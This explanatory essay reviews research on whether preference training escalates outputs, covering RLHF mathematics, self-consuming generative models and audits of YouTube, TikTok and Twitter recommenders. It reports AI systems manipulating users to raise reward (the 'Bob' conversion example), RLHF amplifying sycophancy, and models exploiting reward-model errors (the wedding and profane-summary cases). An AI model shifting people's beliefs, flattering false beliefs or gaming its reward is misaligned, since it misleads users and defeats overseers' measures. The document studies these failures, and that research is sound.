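Repeated training on users' picks can turn a small preference into a large skew in a model's outputs. Suppose half of a model's pictures are vivid and half are muted, and users choose between two at a time. When the pictures differ, they pick the vivid one 55% of the time. After one round, 52.5% of the picked pictures are vivid. If the developer trains each version only on the picks from the last, the share reaches 73% after ten rounds and 96% after thirty. But if a fifth of the training data always comes from the original half-and-half collection, the share never gets above about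 60%. If users slightly preferred muted pictures instead, training only on their picks would remove almost all the vivid ones.

This example keeps people's taste fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let it move with what people see. Each round has two steps:

$$p_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}} + \eta\,\text{picks}(p_t, w_t)$$

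$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

In the first step, the new model's output *p* is a mixture of fixed reference data and outputs that users picked from the previous model, where η is the share of user-picked outputs. In the second step, users' taste *w* moves toward the average features of the new model's output, at a speed set by β.

When η is 1, meaning there is no reference data, any output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough lead both in the model and in people's taste. The system then has as many possible end points as there are outputs, and chance events early on can determine which one it reaches. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same end point from any start. Experiments with small image and text models matched the theory.

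The winning output doesn't have to be extreme and could be a sunset. In the main version of the model, outputs also come from a fixed list, so it describes collapse better than it describes a generator that keeps producing new, slightly stronger outputs. The model does show that a developer can change where the process ends by mixing in other data, without changing the users.

### When the system can change its judge

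Even a considered judgment is an unreliable guide if the system can influence the person who makes it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem, building on earlier work by Carroll, Russell and others on recommenders that shift tastes. Its simplest example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy content. If the system shows it to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more.

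Bob gives the first conspiracy item −100 points but, once converted, gives each later one +100. After three items the total is +100, so a system that adds up his reactions as they happen will convert him, even though Bob before his conversion would object to every item.

The outcome depends on which Bob does the judging. If θ stands for a person's state of mind and *R* for the reward that a person in that state gives, the developer could add up rewards over *H* steps in at least three ways:

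$$\text{as they happen: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t} \qquad \text{by the initial self: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0} \qquad \text{by the final self: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}$$

If the system follows Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if the developer first asks for his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the same rule keeps him one. Collecting new preferences later may not help, since he will say he wants to stay as he is. Judging by his final preferences is even more permissive, because converting Bob earns reward after a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard RLHF, in which annotators judge an answer after reading it. They rate an answer highly if its flattery or air of authority has won them over.

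No single planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people. Russell worried most about systems that plan far ahead. Carroll and colleagues agree that a short horizon rules out slow manipulation, and that Bob's conversion doesn't benefit the system until the third step. But clickbait benefits the system immediately and harms it only later, when people stop trusting the recommendations. Only a system with a longer horizon takes that harm into account, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

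Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified setting in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't go back after changing. If the changed person gives a higher average reward than the system could get from the original one, a system that maximizes total reward, counting each reward as it is given, will change the person, provided it plans far enough ahead. The theorem doesn't imply that the more rewarding state is the more extreme one. If gardeners gave higher ratings than conspiracy theorists, the system would have an incentive to get people interested in gardening.

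Someone who thinks optimization escalates can use this work to argue against the conditional view. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including ones designed to respect changing preferences, and find faults in all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, while others are so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. If no objective is safe, and competition favors whatever holds attention, then developers' freedom to choose a good signal may do little in practice to prevent escalation.

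The reply is that these objectives fail in different directions, with only some of them converting Bob, as the conditional view would lead one to expect. Companies that want engagement also don't always train on the crudest signal. At Meta, Nie and colleagues used trained annotators' choices as the main reward because models could too easily exploit predictions of users' reactions. This is only modest support, since it comes from one company whose annotators were still judging which reply was more engaging.

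The conditional view can be tested, although proponents of the demand-side explanation object that "it depends" can fit any result. A developer could train two copies of a model on feedback from the same users, one on whether they kept chatting and the other on their ratings a day later. If both copies became equally intense, the choice of signal would matter much less than the conditional view implies.

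### Where the three accounts disagree

The two accounts lead to different predictions about what a researcher would find if outputs became more extreme, and what would happen if a company tried to stop the escalation.

| Point in dispute | Optimization escalates | Users set the level | Signal and safeguards decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of preference | People pick the stronger of two versions right up to the limit | Each person has a favorite level, and most favorites are mild | Quick reactions and considered ratings favor different levels |
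| Who initiates | The chatbot's replies get stronger before the user's requests do | The user's requests get stronger first | The chatbot moves first only if its training rewarded doing so |
| Whether taste shifts | After months of use, people choose stronger items from a fixed menu | Users' menu choices change no more than those of similar non-users | Choices move toward whatever the training rewarded, which may be milder |
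| Average user or minority | Output rises for most users | Only people who already wanted extreme material get it | Pooled training moves everyone, while personalized training can move a few people a long way |
| Effect of safeguards | Output gathers just below the new limit, and looser rivals gain users | Most people notice little, and those who want more go elsewhere | Output becomes milder and stays so while the safeguards last |

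## What the mathematics of preference optimization predicts

Once people's preferences are given, the training objective determines what an ideal model would produce. This makes it possible to calculate how far a slight preference can move a model and which of the developer's choices determine whether the movement stops. Mathematics can't establish whether people keep picking the stronger of two outputs or prefer a particular strength.

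### The exponential formula

For a single prompt, the training objective from the first section is a sum over the possible outputs *y*:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the probabilities that maximize it, take each output's probability under the reference model and multiply it by the exponential of its reward divided by β:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

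*Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. A smaller β weakens the penalty and strengthens the reweighting.

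*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied this formula in an experiment that rewarded a language model for continuing a text in ways that a classifier judged positive. The researchers knew the exact reward, so they could sample many continuations from the original model, reweight them with the formula, and compare the result with what training achieved.

The formula is easier to use as a ratio between two outputs *a* and *b*:

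$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that people choose *a* over *b* equal the exponential of the reward gap. If people choose *a* 60 times out of 100, the odds are 1.5. Training then multiplies the ratio of *a*'s probability to *b*'s by 1.5 at β = 1, and by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, at β = 0.1.

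### How a 60–40 preference takes over

Suppose 90% of a model's horror stories are mild, 9% are strong and 1% are extreme, and that readers choose each level over the one below it 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.405. The last two rows of the table assume different preferences, described below.

| Readers' preferences | Penalty | Mild | Strong | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
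| Before training | none | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Each level beats the one below | β = 1 | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Each level beats the one below | β = 0.1 | 2% | 13% | 85% |
| Strong beats mild, mild beats extreme | β = 1 | 86% | 13% | 0.6% |
| Strong beats mild, mild beats extreme | β = 0.1 | 15% | 85% | near 0% |

At β = 1, a reader would hardly notice the difference. At β = 0.1, extreme stories go from the rarest output to the usual one, even though readers still choose the milder of two neighboring levels 40% of the time.

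Ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1 if each round takes the previous round's model as its reference. Each round then multiplies the ratio of strong to mild stories by 1.5, so ten rounds multiply it by 1.5¹⁰. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, the second round repeats the first, and the shares stay at 85%, 13% and 2% however many rounds follow.

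Other options fall in between, such as the running average of earlier and later models that Meta used for its character chatbots. In a simple version, each round's reference averages the log probabilities of the current model, with weight α, and the original model, with weight 1 − α. The shares then settle at the values a single round with a penalty of β(1 − α) would produce. With β = 1 and α = 0.9, those are again 2%, 13% and 85%.

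If readers still prefer strong stories to mild ones by 60 to 40, but prefer mild stories to extreme ones by the same margin, then at β = 0.1, 85% of the stories are strong and only about three in 100,000 are extreme. Optimization concentrates output at the intensity readers most prefer, so when that intensity is in the middle of the range, output does not keep escalating toward the extreme.

After one round at β = 1, the two cases look almost the same, with strong stories at 13% in both. They differ mainly in the rare extreme stories, which double in one case and fall by about a third in the other. A sample of 300 stories would contain roughly six extreme ones in the first case and two in the second. Stronger output after one round is therefore weak evidence of where later rounds would lead, unless a study samples enough output to measure how often extreme stories occur.

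An output that is rare at the start can still dominate if β is low enough. If an output starts with a share of one in a million and people prefer it to everything else by 69 to 31, the margin of extreme over mild in the first example, its share rises to about 0.3% at β = 0.1 and to 92% at β = 0.05.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the formula that the penalty prevents collapse, since every output the reference model can produce keeps some probability. This is a weak guarantee. At β = 0.05, 99.7% of the stories in the first example would be extreme, and only about one in 120,000 would be mild. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself creates the pressure toward a single output. The penalty only opposes that pressure, and developers have to tune it. The paper proposes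 dividing each output's reward by its probability, so that the model would produce outputs in proportion to their rewards.

### Repeated rounds with inconsistent preferences

The story example assumes that readers' preferences form a consistent ranking. They might instead form a cycle, which no set of scores can represent. For example, readers shown two stories at a time could choose a strong story over a mild one and an extreme story over a strong one, but a mild story over an extreme one.

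Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a training method that doesn't assume a consistent ranking. It rewards an output for how often it beats other outputs, so the result depends on which outputs people get to compare. Besides the penalty, the developer chooses α, the weight of the current model in the reference, and λ, the fraction of the compared outputs that come from the current model. The rest come from a fixed source. Chen and colleagues prove that the model settles at the same mixture of outputs from any starting point if

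$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\lVert P - \tfrac{1}{2} \big\rVert < 1$$

*P* is the table of win rates, and the double bars measure how far the table as a whole is from 50–50 splits. (The paper's β is the inverse of the β used here.) For the first set of horror stories, that distance is about 0.24. If people compare only the current model's outputs, the condition holds at β = 1 as long as α is below 0.88. At β = 0.1, the condition fails even with a fixed reference, so the guarantee no longer applies, but this doesn't prove that anything goes wrong.

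When preferences are circular, the model may oscillate, drifting from mild outputs to strong to extreme and back to mild. If the reference is always the latest model and preferences among three outputs form a symmetrical circle, the model never settles. With a fixed reference and 60–40 preferences, it oscillates only if β is below about 0.06. Anyone who watched only a few rounds could mistake the drift from mild to extreme for lasting escalation.

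When preferences form a consistent ranking, with wider gaps in rank giving wider margins, training can collapse the model onto the top-ranked answer. If the reference is always the latest model, the model ends up giving only that answer. If the original model keeps some weight in the reference, other answers survive, but their share can become tiny as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows. Chen and colleagues call this outcome "extreme", meaning that one answer has nearly all the probability, though the answer itself could be bland.

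They tested the theory on HelpSteer, a collection of 35,331 chatbot answers with human ratings on several qualities. From these they built tables of preferences among four answers, keeping 4,924 with a consistent ranking and 118 with circular preferences. They then applied the update formula 3,000 times to each table, without training a language model. Concentration and oscillation both increased as the penalty weakened or the reference followed the current model more closely. Circular preferences were rare, and some probably arose because each pair of answers was compared on a randomly chosen quality, so collapse looks like a more common risk than oscillation for ordinary chatbot answers.

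### Retraining on what users pick

Retraining an image generator only on the pictures users pick has the same effect without a reward model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach and colleagues show that if users choose from a very large number of pictures each time, one round of retraining multiplies each picture's share of the output by the exponential of its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. After *t* rounds, the generator matches the result of a single round of RLHF with β = 1/*t*. The rounds compound in the same way as the ten gentle rounds above.

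Real users choose from only a few pictures at a time, which slows the process. When they choose from four, as on Midjourney, a picture's share of the output can grow at most fourfold in a round, however much people like it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to how much the current outputs vary in appeal, so it shrinks as the outputs become more alike.

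The process ends with the most popular outputs that the original generator could already make. The theory therefore puts a ceiling on escalation, but the proof assumes that each new generator reproduces the users' picks exactly. A real network generalizes from its training data, so one trained on ever stronger pictures might make something stronger than any of them, which the theory doesn't cover.

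Ferbach and colleagues also trained image generators on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, including airplanes and frogs. They used a classifier's scores in place of user preferences. When airplanes scored highest, the generator's output collapsed to airplanes. In a second experiment, pictures scored higher the more confidently the classifier could assign them to any class. The mix of classes still became increasingly uneven over the rounds, because some classes are easier to recognize than others. A trait that nobody chooses can therefore spread if it tends to accompany something that people do choose.

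Mixing in real pictures kept the classes roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then leveled off. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the generator stays within a fixed distance of the real data if user-picked pictures make up less than 1/*K* of the training set, where *K* is the number of pictures users choose from. With four pictures to choose from, the limit is a quarter.

Wei and colleagues ran similar experiments with their model of shifting tastes. When users started out wanting airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they started out wanting cats, cats came to dominate instead. How fast tastes shifted made little difference, so repeated selection contributed more to the outcome than changing taste did. When 90% of the pictures in each round were real, all ten classes stayed close to their original shares, whichever class users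 first wanted.

The developer can use less real data by choosing it carefully. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% of the output each. Evenly mixed real data failed to do this when it made up half of the training set, but a mixture designed to protect those four classes succeeded with a third. By the same logic, a developer who wanted to keep mild stories available could add more of them to each round's training data.

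These safeguards may not withstand sabotage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated attackers who chose pictures to mislead the next generator, and found that a limited amount of real data did not stop them.

### Traits that come along with reward

In the horror example, readers compare stories that differ only in intensity. Real answers differ in many ways at once, and people may reward intensity without meaning to. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how to work out which traits will grow. Let *g* measure any trait of an answer, such as whether it agrees with a user's false belief. For a given prompt, the exponential formula implies that

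$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

The left side is the change in the trait's average level. The covariance on the right is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to get more weight, and negative when they tend to get less. With a strong penalty, the average rises if answers with the trait score higher on average than answers without it.

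With a weak penalty, a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction in which training shifts the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and half of the model's answers correct it and score 1. Another 49% agree with it and score 0, and the last 1% agree so charmingly that they score 2. Agreement scores much lower on average, and at β = 1 it falls from 50% of answers to 29%. At β = 0.1 it rises to 99.8%, and nearly all the answers are the charming kind. A developer who tested only β = 1 would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

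How much training changes the output also depends on the starting model. If the model already gives the same answer nearly every time, training has little to reweight. Training can change the output most on prompts where the model sometimes agrees with the user and sometimes corrects them.

Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one. The kind of answer that wins more comparisons can therefore have the lower average score. If agreement wins nine comparisons by 60 to 40 and loses the tenth by 99 to 1, correction gets the higher average score because the one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

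To measure how often reward models favor agreement with the user, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

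The model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. The same optimization pressure applied to every prompt, but it made some answers more honest and others less honest, depending on which answers the reward models scored higher. This is strong evidence that optimization has no built-in direction. An average over many prompts can therefore hide large changes in both directions.

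The researchers conjecture that sycophancy grows more when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because people favor answers that match their own beliefs. Users who rate their own chats are judging answers to their own prompts, while paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's. If the conjecture is right, replacing annotator ratings with user ratings would increase sycophancy even if the two groups had identical tastes.

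Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts points when a model agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest deduction that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level, and prove that no other correction with this effect changes the trained model less. The approach would work for any trait that a developer can detect reliably. The main difficulty is detection, because a model trained against a flawed detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

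### When the score and the preference part ways

The analysis so far assumes that rewards accurately summarize what people choose. Real reward models make mistakes, and the exponential formula magnifies those mistakes just as it magnifies accurate differences in reward. At β = 0.1, an output that the reward model overrates by one point gets about 22,000 times the weight it should.

Lambert describes the classic demonstration of overoptimization, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton published in 2023. Consulting people throughout training was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When the small model had more parameters, the fall began later and was more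 gradual. These models were tiny by current standards, so the curves are now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern is still the standard picture of overoptimization. A later section covers a commercial case, the failed twelfth version of Meta's character chatbots.

The curves show that quality eventually falls, but not what the bad output looks like. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes samples from a model trained too much against a reward model. They are crude and nearly unreadable, and the summaries of quite different posts end in almost the same profane plea for help. This would count as escalation on a scale of profanity, but probably no one preferred those summaries. Extreme output can come from a reward model's errors as well as from people's tastes. Fresh human comparisons can help distinguish the two, because if people reject the extreme version, the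 fault is in the reward model.

Developers often retrain the reward model on the latest language model's output to correct such errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that this retraining can reinforce the errors instead, especially when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. Each round's output influences how the reward model will score the next round, and standard training ignores that influence. The language model moves toward outputs that the reward model overrates, and developers then retrain the reward model on those outputs. Adding a penalty for this influence prevented this failure in small simulations and improved the answers of a language model with about a billion parameters.

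Overoptimization can also produce pleasant outputs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) recounts how Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally overoptimized a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model then steered every story it was given to a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model broke off the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

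Christiano's explanation fits the exponential formula. The reward depended only on how positive the continuation sounded, so the same ending scored highest for every prompt. The reward model also measured sentiment poorly, and it probably rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events. Dharna and colleagues suggest instead that the human raters had consistently favored stories about weddings. In that case the reward model reflected the raters' preferences accurately, and the mistake was rewarding only positive sentiment.

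The stories became more cheerful until they reached the highest-scoring event, and they stayed there. They escalated in happiness, but not in violence, sex or anger. This was also a collapse in variety, since every plot led to that same event. The chatbot that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions, which also began to use more exclamation marks, is a much milder case.

The wedding story became known through Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which also attributed the narrow range of answers from another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, to RLHF. The post now carries a correction, because OpenAI had apparently not used RLHF on that model. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that the results didn't reproduce in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Models trained with RLHF sometimes gave more varied answers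 than models trained without it. Collapse is therefore a risk of optimizing too hard for a narrow reward, which ordinary preference training doesn't always do.

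## What audits and experiments on recommendation systems found

Recommendation systems provide evidence of what happened when companies optimized for real people's clicks and viewing time, whereas the mathematics describes what training would do with a given set of preferences. Researchers have also studied these systems for much longer than they have studied chatbots.

The rabbit-hole hypothesis combines three claims: recommendations get more extreme as viewers follow them, viewers follow them, and their opinions change as a result. Most studies test only one of these. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish rabbit holes from filter bubbles, in which a system keeps showing people material like what they have already watched. A filter bubble can be completely one-sided without getting more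 extreme, so finding one is not evidence of escalation.

### Automated accounts that follow recommendations

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) looked for a path to the far right on YouTube, using public data on more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels, with comments from nearly 6 million users. People who commented on two groups of less extreme channels, the "alt-lite" and the "intellectual dark web", were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" channels. YouTube also recommended alt-right channels to viewers of the less extreme ones, though the researchers found no direct recommendations from mainstream news to the alt-right. As Liu and colleagues point out, the study can't separate the effect of the recommendations from the viewers' own preferences.

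Ledwich and Zaitsev (2020) reached the opposite conclusion about where YouTube's recommendations lead. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) report in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* that neither team collected recommendations through accounts with a watch history. Both studies therefore measured what YouTube recommends to users with no watch history.

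Haroon and colleagues gave their automated accounts a history. They trained 100,000 of them, each on 100 videos from one of five political groups running from very left to very right. Each account then opened its homepage, picked a starting video and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times. To place a video on a left-right scale, the researchers found Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many well-known left-wing figures (*L*) and right-wing figures (*R*) those users followed:

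$$\text{slant} = \frac{R-L}{R+L}$$

If 90 of those follows went to right-wing figures and 10 to left-wing ones, the video scored +0.8.

YouTube adapted to the accounts' politics. The first homepage video was very right-wing 65.5% of the time for the very-right accounts and very left-wing 58% of the time for the very-left ones. But the slant barely changed along the trail of recommendations, going from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left ones. The three more moderate groups showed no such rise.

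Those averages cover only videos from the account's own group, and every very-right video scores at least +0.6, so the averages can't show whether an account saw more very-right videos and fewer moderate ones. The very-right accounts did see this shift. Their share of very-right videos was 70% above its starting level at the first recommendation and still 37% above it at the twentieth. The very-left accounts saw no comparable increase.

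Slant also depends on who shares a video, regardless of its content. Even a mild speech on farm subsidies would score +1 if only fans of right-wing politicians shared it. Haroon and colleagues therefore also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, radical or otherwise problematic. These rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined, perhaps because the earlier researchers' lists didn't include the more obscure channels recommended at later steps. About 36% of all accounts, and 32% of centrist accounts, received at least one such recommendation.

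This doubling is the audit's best evidence for a rabbit hole, but it starts from a small number and describes a viewer who accepts every recommendation. Haroon and colleagues had no data on which recommendations real people would click.

TikTok's recommendation system behaved differently depending on the subject. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated accounts for up to 16 days in September 2025 and January 2026. They gave most accounts an interest in flat-earth theories, vaccines, climate change or US politics, and a side to support. A language model decided which videos each account should watch in full, like and bookmark. In the September runs, the accounts also watched, liked and bookmarked any cooking videos they were shown, so the researchers could compare a divisive interest with a harmless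 one.

Cooking videos mostly displaced videos on divisive topics. Of the 32 accounts that started with only a divisive interest, the eight interested in climate change saw a total of just 6 videos on it, and the eight interested in vaccines saw 126. The flat-earth accounts saw 735 videos on their subject before cooking displaced it. Politics was the exception, with 5,117 videos. It quickly grew to between 60% and 80% of the feed and stayed there.

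Accounts that supported one political side mostly received videos from that side, with no drift over time. Four other accounts liked videos from both sides. The political videos they received leaned heavily left from the start and slightly more so by the end, which Pecher and colleagues think may reflect events in the United States at the time. Four accounts over nine days is too small a sample to show much about TikTok in general.

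The cooking result also needs some caution because cooking is unusually popular on TikTok and the accounts rewarded every cooking video they were shown. The researchers recorded each video's topic and political side but not its intensity, so the audit would not detect a feed becoming much angrier if the proportion of left-wing and right-wing videos stayed the same.

### Who watches extremist channels

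*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) tracked how 1,181 American adults responded to YouTube's recommendations. Between July and December 2020, participants ran a browser extension that logged the videos they watched and the recommendations displayed alongside those videos.

Only 6.1% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. Many of the viewers had expressed hostile attitudes toward women in a survey two years earlier. For "alternative" channels, a milder category, the researchers' model predicted less than half a minute of viewing a week for people with the lowest hostility scores and 383 minutes for people with the highest. The second figure is very uncertain, ranging from 76 to 1,933 minutes, but even the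 low end is far above the first figure.

About 85% of extremist-channel views came from people who subscribed to at least one such channel. Among participants who subscribed to no alternative or extremist channels, only 3% followed a recommendation to such a channel. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that YouTube was leading large numbers of ordinary viewers to extremists in 2020. But 3% could still be millions of people on a platform as large as YouTube, and Chen and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound.

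Subscriptions are also an imperfect measure of what people originally wanted. Someone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and then subscribed would appear in the 2020 data as a loyal viewer who had not needed persuading. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may have radicalized the most susceptible people before their study began. Recommendations also helped keep this audience supplied, since 41% of those shown beside an extremist-channel video led to another.

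### Bots that copy a real viewer

Viewing records don't show what a person would have watched if they had only followed the recommendations. To estimate this, Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed counterfactual bots that copy a real user's history and then follow only the recommendations.

They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then continued with the person's next 60 videos. The second always took the top "up next" recommendation, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored every video for partisanship and calculated

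$$\text{user preference} = y_{\text{user}} - y_{\text{recommendations}}$$

where *y* is the partisanship of the videos each bot watched. If a person's own videos average 0.20 and the "up next" videos average 0.05, the difference of 0.15 counts as the person's preference. A negative result would mean that the recommendations were more partisan than the person.

The differences were positive for all three rules, and largest for people who watched the most far-right videos. They did not change over the 60 steps, so following recommendations for longer didn't lead to more partisan videos. This was also true after a person had watched several far-right videos in a row, when a system that overreacted to recent viewing might have recommended many more.

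In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of someone who had never watched far-right videos. The sidebar adjusted just as quickly when the bots had first watched 120 far-right videos. The homepage took longer to adjust after a long history, and a few far-right videos were still appearing there 90 videos after the switch.

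This design makes a steady push toward the extreme look unlikely on YouTube in early 2023. It is weaker evidence that preferences come from the user alone, because the real people had chosen their videos while YouTube was offering them recommendations. Someone who picked the most partisan of 30 suggestions every time would count as having a strong preference, even though YouTube had supplied every video. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and the researchers scored whole channels instead of individual videos.

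### Feeds ranked by engagement

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows recent posts from the accounts a person follows. For each of 806 users, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from each feed in February 2023, mixed them together and asked the user about every tweet.

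The tweets that Twitter ranked highly were angrier than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Users felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading them. Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

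Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, showing each user the ten they most wanted to see. This feed was calmer than Twitter's ranking, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Many tweets tied because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see each one. Breaking those ties against hostile tweets made the feed much less hostile without making it more one-sided.

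This is strong evidence that the choice of feedback signal matters. If Twitter ranked the same tweets by what users say they want, those users would get a calmer feed. But the study compares feeds at a single moment, so it shows that engagement ranking raises the level of anger, but not whether the level keeps rising. The study also used only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement.

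A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some kinds of engagement cause more trouble than others. It surveyed 715 American users of X about their values in the fall of 2024 and used a language model to identify the values in their feeds. Users' values correlated positively with those expressed by the accounts they followed (0.30 on average) but negatively with those in the posts X promoted from those accounts (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study Republicans showed a very slight match.

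People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did not, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values. People often reply because they disagree. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and are then shown more of them. They haven't tested the loop directly, and their data included only about 65 replies. If they are right, a feed could become more provocative even if no one comes to like provocative posts more.

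A recommendation system that promotes agitating posts will appear to favor whichever group posts more of them. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalyzed the 2023 Twitter data and found that right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed. The advantage disappeared once they controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Elon Musk had replied to or reposted the account, and its verification status. Musk's account reached 94 of 376 users in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. The analysis is correlational, but it is consistent with the mathematics of how optimization also increases traits correlated with reward.

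### Experiments on what people believe

Liu and colleagues tested opinions directly, in four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Half of them saw two recommendations that agreed with the previous video and two that disagreed, while the other half saw three that agreed and one that disagreed. The average participant watched for 23 minutes.

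The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos chosen was 12 percentage points lower with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones. But people's opinions, measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), hardly changed. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. A shift of 0.04 would result if about one person in six moved up one step on every five-point question. Most comparisons showed no significant effect. The two exceptions, both from the same experiment, were small shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative video.

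The null result is more informative because the same experiment did detect a small effect. Among moderates who received slanted recommendations, those whose first video was conservative ended up slightly more conservative than those whose first video was liberal. A whole session of one-sided material could shift people's views a little, but changing the recommendations from balanced to slanted usually had no detectable effect.

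The fourth experiment comes closest to testing escalation. Liu and colleagues assigned 1,032 people to a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either stayed at the same level or became more extreme. The rising sequences had no detectable effect on opinions compared with the steady ones. The researchers had to construct these sequences themselves because YouTube's real recommendations didn't get more extreme, and extreme videos led to slightly milder ones.

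Participants in the fourth experiment couldn't choose their videos, so it doesn't show whether they would have picked stronger ones. It also didn't measure whether watching increasingly strong videos made people want more of them. It tested whether the videos changed people's views on one economic policy, but people can develop a taste for videos that don't persuade them.

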